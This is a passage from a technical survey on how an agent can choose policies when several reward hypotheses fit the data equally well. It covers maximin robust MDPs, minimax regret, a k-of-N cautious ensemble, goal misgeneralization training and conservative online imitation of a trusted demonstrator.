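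Rectangular sets are popular because planning with them takes little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* gives an algorithm that takes longer than ordinary dynamic programming only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the task's length and the required accuracy. It also proves that the result is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first.

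For reward hypotheses, though, the independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot patrols an east room and a west room. Under one hypothesis, the reward is 10 per step in the east room and 0 in the west. Under the other, these rewards are swapped. A robot that divides its time equally averages 5 per step under both. But the smallest rectangular set containing the two hypotheses also contains a reward function that is 0 in both rooms, which is neither of the hypotheses. A robot that maximizes its worst-case reward over that set would stand in a corridor for a guaranteed 1 per step instead of dividing its time between the rooms.

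Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that, in general, robust dynamic programming on a non-rectangular set gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set containing it. This rectangular set can be far larger than the original when there are many states.

### One adversary for the whole problem

Each indistinguishable hypothesis is a complete reward function, and only one of them is true, so it makes more sense to have the adversary choose a single reward function for the whole task. This is also manageable if the transition probabilities are known.

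The trick is to describe a policy by its visit frequencies. Write d(s, a) for the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d. For a finite list of hypotheses R₁, R₂ and so on, the maximin policy solves a linear program:

- Maximize z.
- For every hypothesis i, require that the sum of d(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a) is at least z.
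- For every state s, require that the total frequency of s equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the frequency with which the policy arrives from other states or stays put.
- Allow no negative frequencies.

The policy follows directly from the solution: in state s, take action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

Randomizing can now raise the worst-case average reward. If the overnight agent can't choose D, C has the highest worst-case reward of the remaining options, 35. But an agent that takes B with probability 5/17 and C with probability 12/17 averages about 42.4 under both hypotheses. It gives up some reward under H1 to do better under H2. An adversary who could set the reward of each option separately could make B worth 0 and C worth 35 at the same time, so randomizing between them would not help.

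Gadot and colleagues prove that for any convex set of rewards, the agent and the adversary can choose in either order without changing the result. In the overnight example with D restored, an adversary choosing first would pick p to minimize the agent's best expected reward. Any p from 0.25 to 0.4 limits that reward to 45, and those are exactly the priors at which an averaging agent takes D. So a maximin agent behaves like a Bayesian whose prior the adversary chose. That prior depends on the available rewards and need not reflect anyone's beliefs.

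They then look at a set that contains every reward function within a distance α of some best guess R₀. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the worst-case return is

(return under R₀) − α √(sum of d(s, a)²)

The adversary takes the most reward from the places the policy visits most, so a robust policy spreads out its visits. If we scale the visit frequencies to add up to 1, a robot that does a single thing in a single place loses α, one that divides its time equally between two places loses about 0.71α, and one that divides it equally among ten loses about 0.32α.

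In one test they drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors, which the agent knew nothing about, and averaged each policy's results over the worst 5%. The policy that faced a single adversary did better than the one that faced a separate adversary in each state, and it was less sensitive to a wrong choice of α. They then trained agents on two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill and walking on four legs, and moved a penalty zone after training. When the zone moved far from its training position, their method beat both a standard algorithm and training on many varied reward functions.

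### Penalties that work like an adversary

Reinforcement learning algorithms often include a regularizer, a term in the objective that penalizes certain policies. Some regularizers penalize low entropy, which means that the policy concentrates its choices on a few actions. Others penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, a measure of how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the reference's. Engineers adopted these terms mainly to improve exploration and stabilize training, but mathematically the terms also protect the agent against certain errors in the reward.

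Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) proved in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that when only the rewards are uncertain, and the adversary chooses them separately in each state, planning for the worst case is the same as planning with a penalty that depends on the policy and the shape of the uncertainty set. They extended the result to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also depends on the values of states. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with a penalty and 54.8 seconds by solving the adversary's problem at every step.

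The equivalence also runs the other way, so a familiar penalty has an adversary hidden in it. For a KL penalty, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives the worst-case reduction in the reward of action a in state s as

(1/β) log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

where π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the reference and a smaller β means a stronger penalty. The policy is safe against a fall in the reward of the actions it takes more often than the reference does, up to this amount. For actions it takes less often the logarithm is negative, and the adversary raises the reward, so that the agent regrets neglecting them. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) has a similar result for entropy. There the adversary can look at which states the policy visits, but it can't lower any reward very much.

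This protection can be too weak when hypotheses differ as much as H1 and H2. Suppose the overnight agent's best guess is H1, its reference is the trusted person's behaviour, and β is 1. It takes A almost every time, a hundred times as often as the person does, and the formula protects it against a fall of log 100, or about 4.6, in A's reward. If H2 is true, the fall is 100. A much stronger penalty would change the policy, but the designer can't choose its strength without some idea of how wrong the guess might be. The protected set also depends on the policy, so it is hard to predict which hypotheses it will cover.

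The known equivalences don't cover every useful uncertainty set either. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses worst-case planning against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy but badly on the true reward. Its uncertainty set isn't rectangular, and the paper says the existing analysis of robustness as regularization doesn't cover it.

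### Working from an expert's example

A designer rarely has a list of candidate reward functions. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) derives the set from an expert's behaviour. It assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of k known features, such as the type of ground, with unknown weights between −1 and 1. A vector of weights is consistent if the expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible return under it. Comparing the expert's policy with each alternative rules out some weights, and the remaining ones form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. If several experts have worked in different environments, the agent keeps only the weights that are consistent with all of them. The adversary then picks one vector of weights for the whole task.

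A choice between two routes illustrates the idea. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε set to 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's behavior, since the expert falls short of the best route by at most 20. Maximin takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward function, stays on the top route because the bottom one earns 10 less under the first function.

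The example depends on the expert being fallible. If ε were 0, no policy could beat the expert's under any consistent reward function, so copying the expert would always be a maximin policy. In the example, the two routes would then tie at 90. The method is therefore useful when the expert may be somewhat wrong, or when the agent has to work in a different environment.

Huang and colleagues prove that an exact solution is possible in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the exact algorithm is slow. Their practical one, follow-the-perturbed-leader, plays the game over and over:

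1. The agent adds up all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, plus some random noise, and finds the best policy for that total.
2. The adversary adds up the feature totals of the agent's past policies, plus noise, and picks the consistent weights that give them the lowest reward.
3. After T rounds, the agent adopts a random mixture of its T policies.

The noise keeps either player from being too easy to exploit. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the mixture's guaranteed reward is within

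k² (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T

of the true maximin value. Halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound is also loose: with five features, 5,000 rounds and 90% confidence it comes to about 4.6, when no weight can exceed 1. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, each carrying a small penalty, to reach a goal worth 10. The maximin agent then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid in which a fifth of the squares were a new, red terrain. Over 100 runs, it never entered a red square, and it kept the expert's preferences among the other four terrains. A comparison agent that assigned red a random penalty sometimes walked through it. When the researchers randomized the direction of one move in ten, the maximin agent kept further away from red and only occasionally landed on it.

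Huang and colleagues selected maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every consistent reward function. Their results are therefore weak evidence about worlds where the agent can only reach the goal by going through something new.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some methods are cautious but less extreme than maximizing the worst-case reward. In the k-of-N method, the agent repeatedly draws N reward functions at random from its beliefs, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average reward across those k. If k equals N, the agent maximizes expected reward. As N grows with k fixed at 1, it approaches maximin over all the reward functions it considers possible.

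When the overnight agent uses 1-of-N, an option that does worse under H2, such as A or C, gets its H1 reward only if all N draws are H1, which has probability p^N. At even odds with N = 2, A is worth 25, C 41.25 and D 45, so the agent takes D. It switches to A once p passes about 0.68, or about 0.96 with N = 20. The agent remains cautious, but strong enough evidence or a strong enough prior can lead it to choose A.

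In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could discover cautious behaviour this way without being told which actions were safe. They represented the agent's beliefs with an ensemble of neural networks that predict rewards, each trained with different starting values and a different order of examples. Their predictions tend to agree for familiar cases and differ for new ones.

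In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, in effect asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. An agent that relied on a single network almost never asked for help. The 1-of-20 agent, when it prepared for each picture separately, asked 89% of the time for clothing and 68% for letters. The letters it tried to name were mostly those that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits, it asked less than 2% of the time.

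The figures were much lower, 29% for clothing and between 3% and 6% for letters, when the agent had to find one policy for all the new pictures together. In that case, the adversary chooses a reward function that is worst on average over thousands of pictures, which isn't the worst for each of them. When the agent prepares for one picture at a time, the adversary can choose the worst reward function for that picture.

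Other tasks made caution harder to recognize:

- *No safe action.* Higher digits earned more when right and lost more when wrong. Shown clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower digits.
- *Help that isn't always there.* A signal showed whether help was available, and asking without it brought a penalty. The cautious agents asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't, choosing low digits instead.
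- *Driving.* In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. In the test they also appeared on it. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others nearly always drove at full speed.

In the driving task, some of the networks had learned that hitting things is bad anywhere, and the method gives the most pessimistic networks the most influence. This helps only if the ensemble contains such networks. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained on 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, the method produced no caution, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably brings reward. An ensemble can fail in a worse way when the hypotheses are indistinguishable. If the training process happens to favour H1, all the networks may learn H1, and then the worst case is still H1 however many networks are sampled. The starting values and the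 training method act as a prior that nobody chose with H2 in mind.

The method also has practical limits. The present version needs exact evaluation of each policy and assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities.

### When a single hypothesis dictates the choice

Critics of maximin object that the most extreme hypothesis determines the choice. Suppose the overnight agent can choose only between D and a new option that pays 1,000 under H1 and 44 under H2. Under maximin, it takes D, forgoing a possible gain of 955 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if everyone involved is nearly certain of H1. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics acknowledges that the minimax principle sometimes leads to unreasonable conclusions, and that a statistician should then prefer the procedure with the larger maximum risk. In some problems, the rule's choice does not depend on the data at all.

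A hypothesis can also cause problems for maximin if it doesn't distinguish between the options. If we add Armstrong and Mindermann's habit account, under which every reward is 0, to the original example, all four options have a worst-case reward of 0, and maximin no longer gives any reason to prefer D to B. The addition wouldn't change how an averaging agent ranks the options, because equal rewards can't affect the comparison. Maximin depends on the level of each hypothesis's rewards as well as the differences between options, so adding 100 to every reward under H2 in the original example would make the agent take A.

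The red terrain shows how this rule treats anything new. The expert never walked on red, so the demonstration gave no information about its weight, and the adversary set that weight to the lowest allowed value. The agent would have avoided red just as carefully if red had been the best ground on the map. How far the agent will detour to avoid red depends on the lower limit. With a limit of −0.05, red would have looked better than any of the four familiar terrains at the expert's weights, which ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The rule needs no probabilities, but the agent's choices depend heavily on the limits of the set, much as they would otherwise depend on a prior.

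More demonstrations sometimes remove needless avoidance. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart with an unfamiliar coloured block on either side. One expert had worked with only the blue block, which carried a penalty, and kept away from it. An agent that learned from this expert alone avoided both blocks. After it also learned from an expert who had worked with the yellow block and moved freely past it, the agent moved freely past the yellow block too. A second expert cannot help in this way when no feedback can tell the hypotheses apart.

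Defenders of maximin reply that the designer should trim the set before looking for the worst case. This works well when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses past observations to build a region that contains the true values with a chosen probability, and plans only for the worst case inside it. Nilim and El Ghaoui do something similar, and argue that cruder sets, such as a separate interval for each probability, can make policies very conservative. As data accumulate, the region shrinks and the agent can be less cautious.

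However, feedback can't rule out H2 while keeping H1. That takes a judgement made in advance. This judgement can be rougher than a prior, because the designer only has to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, not how likely each one is. Without any such judgement, the set could contain every reward function with values from 0 to 1, since behaviour alone can't rule any of them out when the person's rationality is unknown. Every policy would then have a worst case of 0.

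A sharp cutoff also makes the agent sensitive to small differences in p, as the averaging agent was. Suppose the designer drops any hypothesis with a probability below 5%. With H1 at 5.1%, the agent takes D and is guaranteed 45. With H1 at 4.9%, it considers only H2 and takes B, which yields nothing if H1 is true. The k-of-N method and Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of priors avoid this abrupt change by reducing a hypothesis's influence gradually, but they again require the designer to supply probabilities.

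## Minimizing the worst-case regret

Maximin ranks options by the least they might earn, even where no other option would have earned more. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available under the same hypothesis, and the agent takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 criticized Wald's worst-case approach as too pessimistic.

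In the overnight example, the best available reward is 100 under H1 and 60 under H2. Subtracting each option's reward from these figures gives its regret:

| Option | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| D | 55 | 15 | 55 |

An agent that must choose a single option chooses C. The maximin choice, D, comes second because its regret is 55 if H1 is true.

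### Judging a policy by what was attainable

Under some hypotheses, every policy earns a low reward. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low worst-case reward doesn't show whether the policy is poor or the situation is hard for every policy. Regret distinguishes the two cases because it compares the policy's reward with the best attainable reward, which is also low in a hard situation.

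This rule avoids the problems that maximin had. Adding Armstrong and Mindermann's habit account to the list changes nothing, because every option has a regret of 0 under it. Adding 100 to every reward under H2 also leaves every regret unchanged, although multiplying those rewards would not. The agent no longer takes D when the only alternative gives a reward of 1,000 under H1 and 44 under H2.

A single hypothesis can still determine the choice if the options' rewards differ enough under it. Suppose that, under a third hypothesis, B gives a reward of 10,000 and the other options give nothing. B's largest regret is still 100, but every other option's is now 10,000, so an agent that can't randomize chooses B however improbable the third hypothesis is. An agent that averages over the hypotheses would at least multiply the 10,000 by the third hypothesis's probability.

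Regret also depends on options that the agent doesn't take. If A becomes unavailable, the best reward under H1 falls from 100 to 60. C's largest regret is then 25 and D's is 15, so the agent switches from C to D, even though it wasn't going to take A. Many decision theorists consider this a flaw in the rule, because A seems irrelevant to whether C is better than D. One can reply that without A, an agent that takes D forgoes much less reward under H1. That is a good reply if the company's owners care about missed opportunities, but if they care only about the reward they get, it is hard to see why A should matter.

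### Randomizing as a hedge

C has its largest regret under H1, where A has none. Let the agent take A with probability x and C otherwise. Its expected regret is then:

- Under H1: 40(1 − x)
- Under H2: 60x + 25(1 − x), which is 25 + 35x

The first figure falls as x grows and the second rises. They are equal when 75x = 15, so the best mixture of A and C is 20% A and 80% C. Its expected regret is 32 under both hypotheses, 8 less than the largest regret from choosing C alone.

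Including B or D can't reduce the worst-case regret any further. If H1 has a probability of 7/15, or about 0.467, A and C are each worth about 46.7 on average, and no option is worth more. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would average 100 × 7/15 + 60 × 8/15, or about 78.7. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 32, so its regret must be at least 32 under one of the hypotheses. Like a maximin agent, a minimax-regret agent thus acts like a Bayesian with a prior that an adversary chose, but here the adversary puts more weight on H1.

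Randomizing helps because the true hypothesis doesn't depend on the agent's coin toss. An adversary who knows the agent's probabilities, but not the result of the toss, can't pick the hypothesis under which the selected option does worst. But the benefit exists only on average. On a night when the agent takes A and H2 is true, the regret is 60, which is more than C could cause under any hypothesis. Owners who face the choice every night may be happy with an average regret of 32, but for a single irreversible decision they might reasonably prefer C.

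Hedging can also leave a large worst-case regret. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, describe a stalled task where either only continuing would work, or only a restart could work, and it would succeed with probability p. If the two cases look the same, every randomized policy has a worst-case regret of at least p/(1 + p). This bound approaches one half as p approaches 1, the same fraction as in the mirror-image theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

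### Finding the policy in a larger problem

For an MDP with a short list of reward functions and known transition probabilities, the calculation is only slightly longer than for maximin. The designer first finds the best possible return under each reward function, then solves a linear program for the visit frequencies that minimize the largest shortfall from these returns.

It gets harder when the feasible set is a continuous region with too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study regions that linear constraints describe, such as upper and lower limits on what each action might be worth. Finding the minimax-regret policy is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their method builds up the adversary's choices gradually:

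1. Start with a few reward functions, each paired with its best policy. Find the policy whose largest regret over this list is smallest.
2. Search the whole region for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is larger than the one found in step 1, add the new reward function and its best policy to the list, and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

The second step used to take most of the time. Regan and Boutilier speed it up with nondominated policies, which are best under at least one reward function in the region. The adversary's comparison policy is always one of these, so the algorithm can solve a small linear program for each. On small random problems, this took roughly a tenth as long as an earlier method.

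The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many independent quantities make up the reward function. In problems with 64 states, there were about two nondominated policies on average when the reward had two independent quantities, and more than 6,000 when it had eight. The time to find them rose from about one second to 22 hours. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove nondominated policies while people are still answering questions about the reward, so the agent can work with a smaller set.

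Those questions are the main purpose of this line of work. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) aims to let people specify a reward function only as precisely as a near-optimal policy requires. The largest remaining regret limits how much further information could be worth, and the reward functions that produce it can help identify what to ask next. Regan and Boutilier report that such questions reduce regret very quickly. In the overnight example, the calculation shows that up to 32 is at stake, but there is no useful question to ask.

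Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem harder still. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of MDPs. Engelen and colleagues show that just checking a given policy's largest regret is hard in general, even for the rectangular sets that make maximin planning tractable.

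Practical progress is still possible. Lutz and colleagues tested an exact search algorithm on 13 problems with up to 501 states, with a limit of five minutes per problem. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for the earlier exact method. It also found the lowest regret of any method on 11 problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. Because the algorithm considers only deterministic policies, it can't hedge by randomizing.

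They mainly study preparing several policies in advance and selecting one later. Going from one policy to two removed all regret in two of the test problems and reduced it substantially in the others. They assume, however, that somebody identifies the true MDP before the agent starts. Engelen and colleagues instead have the agent choose among its prepared policies as evidence comes in. In one of their examples, an agent sets a machine whose true slip level is somewhere between 0 and 1. The worst-case regret is 1/4 with a single setting, 1/16 with a choice of three, and 1/64 with a choice of five.

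An overnight agent that has prepared both A and B would have no regret if anyone could tell it which hypothesis was true. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) constructs environments where one informative experiment reduces the worst-case regret to zero, while an agent that can only watch always has some. No such experiment exists when the hypotheses are indistinguishable.

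### How much the feedback leaves open

A designer can use the same calculation to judge the feedback itself. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that keeps some reward functions and excludes the rest:

- *A demonstration by an optimal expert* keeps the reward functions under which no policy beats the expert's.
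- *A demonstration by an expert who may be slightly wrong* keeps those under which the expert comes within a margin t of the best return.
- *A demonstration by a noisily rational expert* keeps those for which noisy rationality predicts exactly the expert's action frequencies.
- *A comparison of two runs* keeps those under which the preferred run has at least as high a return. If the designer knows how often the person would prefer it, only reward functions that predict this frequency remain.
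- *A comparison of two policies* works the same way with expected returns. Lazzati and Metelli introduce this kind of feedback for cases where a person judges how two other agents behave.

Once these constraints have fixed the feasible set, the designer specifies what the result is for, by giving the loss L(R, x) from producing output x when the true reward function is R. Lazzati and Metelli choose

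x* = the x that minimizes { max over feasible R of L(R, x) }

If x is a policy and the loss is its regret, this is minimax regret. The largest loss x* can incur is their measure of how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose at hand. For the overnight task, this loss is 32, or 40 if the agent can't randomize.

They point out that most reward-learning algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. An overnight agent that did this would choose A or B, with a possible regret of 60 or 100, and its designer would not know either figure in advance.

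Their own algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows and outputs their midpoint, so the error is at most half the gap between them.

A small simulation illustrates this. A vehicle travels five steps along a three-lane road and passes balls, squares and triangles, which a simulated person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left. Alice's true preference for steering right is 0.39. The algorithm received six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs. Given this feedback, her preference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm output the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing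 an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have given an error of up to 1.64.

The algorithm estimates a preference but doesn't choose a policy. Since the range includes negative values, the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. An agent that had to choose between them would risk a regret of 0.62 by steering right and 1.02 by steering left. If it steered right with probability 1.02/1.64, or about 62%, its largest expected regret would fall below 0.4.

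### Policy decisions that data cannot settle

Economists use the same formula for choosing public policies. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a government that can apply a new policy to everyone, to no one, or to a random fraction of the population. Other countries have tried the policy, and the government assumes only that its effects are similar, within a known limit, in countries with similar characteristics. Even perfect data from abroad might not show whether the policy would help or harm at home. If the government knew that the benefit lay between −L and U, it would minimize its worst-case regret by applying the policy to a fraction U/(L + U) of the population. In practice, it has to estimate those bounds from noisy data.

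Montiel Olea and colleagues examine three common standards for such decisions. The first is to reject dominated rules, but under their assumptions about noise, no rule is dominated, not even one that ignores the data. The second, maximin, leads the government to keep the status quo regardless of the data. In their main example, the status quo has a known value of 0 and adoption could always turn out worse, so even excellent results abroad would not change the decision.

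Minimax regret does use the data, but when the ambiguity is large relative to the noise, infinitely many rules satisfy it. In the example, this happens once the possible difference between the home country and its most similar neighbour exceeds about 1.25 standard errors of the neighbour's estimate. The natural rules among these combine the estimates into a weighted sum and adopt the policy more readily as that sum rises, and they all randomize for at least some data.

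In one illustration, the possible difference is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9. One minimax-regret rule treats nobody if the neighbour's estimate is below about −18.75 and everybody if it is above about 18.75, and the fraction treated rises linearly in between. Under another, the fraction treated follows an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1. For an estimate of 19, the first rule treats everybody and the second treats about 90%.

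Both rules have their largest regret when the neighbour's true effect is 0, when the effect at home could be anything from −18.75 to 18.75. Any rule that treats half the population on average in that case has a regret of about 9.4. For other values of the neighbour's effect, these rules can differ a good deal, as long as their regret stays below that figure. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest breaking the tie in favour of the rule that randomizes least, because governments may find it hard to give a policy to only some people. In the example, this is the straight-line rule, which never randomizes when the estimated range of effects at home is entirely positive or entirely negative.

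### Training an agent on its worst cases

Regret can also guide the choice of situations an agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies it to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation because the right and wrong goals required much the same behaviour during training. The paper calls each situation, such as a maze layout, a level. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still perform badly on the right one.

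Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. In regret-based training, an adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so it can concentrate on distinguishing levels however rare they are. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of minimax regret therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. Maximizing the worst-case return does not give this guarantee, because the adversary may settle on levels where even the best policy earns little.

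Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze:

- The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner.
- The cheese was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish.
- The mouse used keys to open chests. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, so it could learn to collect every key. Distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests.

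The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the mouse on distinguishing levels. Standard training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and chest mazes and 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary, which could edit levels as well as select them, was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero when the researchers gave the adversary the value of the highest possible return for each level.

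The highest possible return is normally unknown, so the practical methods used the best return the mouse had achieved on that level, which can be far too low. In the chest maze, the mouse rarely did well by chance when there were few chests, so its estimated regret there was small. Training with the flexible adversary then did worse than standard training.

All of this requires that some levels distinguish the goals, even if such levels are rare, and that the reward signal favours the right goal in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. When no feedback can tell the hypotheses apart, no reward signal can reliably favour the right one. If the training signal happened to follow H1, the adversary would only make the agent better at pursuing H1.

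### When the worst case cannot improve

Minimax regret limits the agent's largest regret but doesn't require it to do well where regret is lower. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The agent sometimes faces a T-shaped maze with a goal at one of the two ends, and can't see which. It receives 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Its best option is to toss a coin, which earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1. At other times it faces an ordinary maze, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Its regret there can't exceed 0.9, so an agent that tosses a coin in the T-maze satisfies minimax regret even if it never solves an ordinary maze.

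An adversary that selects levels by regret makes this worse. It trains the agent on T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and stops showing it the mazes where it could still improve.

The same could happen to the overnight agent. Suppose it also has a daytime job, with a known reward function and a regret that can't exceed 30. If the agent will do only one of the jobs and the designer minimizes the larger of the two regrets, the overnight regret of 32 sets the maximum, and the agent can do the daytime job as badly as possible without increasing it. The problem disappears if the agent does both jobs every day and the designer adds the regrets together, because poor daytime work then increases the total under both H1 and H2.

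Beukman and colleagues propose to apply the rule repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour for everything it could observe in those levels.
3. Minimize the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing only what the agent does elsewhere.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

A proof shows that the final policy still satisfies minimax regret and that no round increases the largest regret over the levels that remain. In the T-maze example, the agent still chooses between the two arms at random, and then learns to solve ordinary mazes.

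In one test, the agent had to find the correct lever out of 64. When nothing indicated the answer, the new method and a standard regret-based method both did about as well as random guessing. When the agent could see the answer, the new method always found the lever, while the standard method failed because it had trained almost entirely on the version where the answer was hidden. In another test, simulated robots learned to walk, but the adversary could also give them an unrelated guessing task. A four-legged robot scored 257 with the new method and −50 with the standard one.

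Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they acknowledge that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires knowledge of which observations could occur in which levels, and its guarantees hold only if each round of training converges.

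## Staying close to a trusted person's behaviour

The rules so far all start from a list of reward hypotheses, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to include. An agent that copies a trusted person doesn't need this list, because it can observe what the person does even though it can't observe the true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a perfect record of behaviour doesn't reveal what a person wants, but an imitator can copy the behaviour without knowing the rewards behind it.

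An overnight agent that took the four options as often as the trusted person does would average 44.5 under H1 and 43.9 under H2. If the true reward function is one nobody thought of, the agent still earns whatever the person would have earned, whereas maximin and minimax regret protect only against the functions in the feasible set. The drawback is a regret of 55.5 if H1 is true and 16.1 if H2 is.

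### Acting only where the models agree

Copying is hard because the agent has to learn the person's policy from a limited record. A small error can put the agent in a situation the person never encountered, where the record gives no guidance and the agent makes more errors. If the agent errs in a fraction ε of the situations the person meets, it can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to more errors.

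Most of the theory also assumes that the task restarts, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption. Their imitator has a single unbroken life and learns while it acts:

1. It starts with a prior over many models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
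2. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

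Suppose the overnight agent has two models of the trusted person, starts with equal weights and sets α at 0.01. Model 1 is correct.

| | A | B | C | D | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 70% | |
| Model 2 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 70% | |
| Agent acting alone | 0% | 9% | 10% | 70% | 11% |
| Overall, counting the person's answers | 0.11% | 9.99% | 12.2% | 77.7% | |

The overall frequencies don't match the person's yet, since C is too rare. But no option is more than 1.11 times as likely as it would be with the person in charge. This limit holds whenever the correct model is among those kept, because the minimum can't exceed the person's own probability for an action, and asking adds at most 11% of that probability.

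The agent also learns from asking. Each time the person answers with C, the odds in favour of model 1 double. If the person ever answers with A, the agent can rule out model 2, which assigned A zero probability.

### What the imitator guarantees

Write w for the prior weight of the correct model. Cohen and colleagues prove several results, all of which assume that the correct model is somewhere in the prior:

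- *Requests become rare.* If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most kα⁻³(24/w + 12), where k is the number of actions. The agent may never stop asking altogether, but the probability of asking falls towards zero.
- *The correct model stays in the set.* It remains among the kept models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, which is 98% in the example.
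- *The imitator converges.* If the correct model does stay in the set, the imitator's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's.
- *Unlikely events stay unlikely.* Take any event that would be improbable with the demonstrator always in charge. There is an upper limit on its probability under the imitator, and this limit goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. This result also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

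The last result matters most for safety, but the limit falls very slowly as an event becomes less likely with the person in charge. In the two-model example, over 1,000 nights, the limit is below 1 only for events with less than about one chance in 10^27,000 with the person in charge. So in practice it protects against things the person would never do, but gives little protection against things they would do once in a million years.

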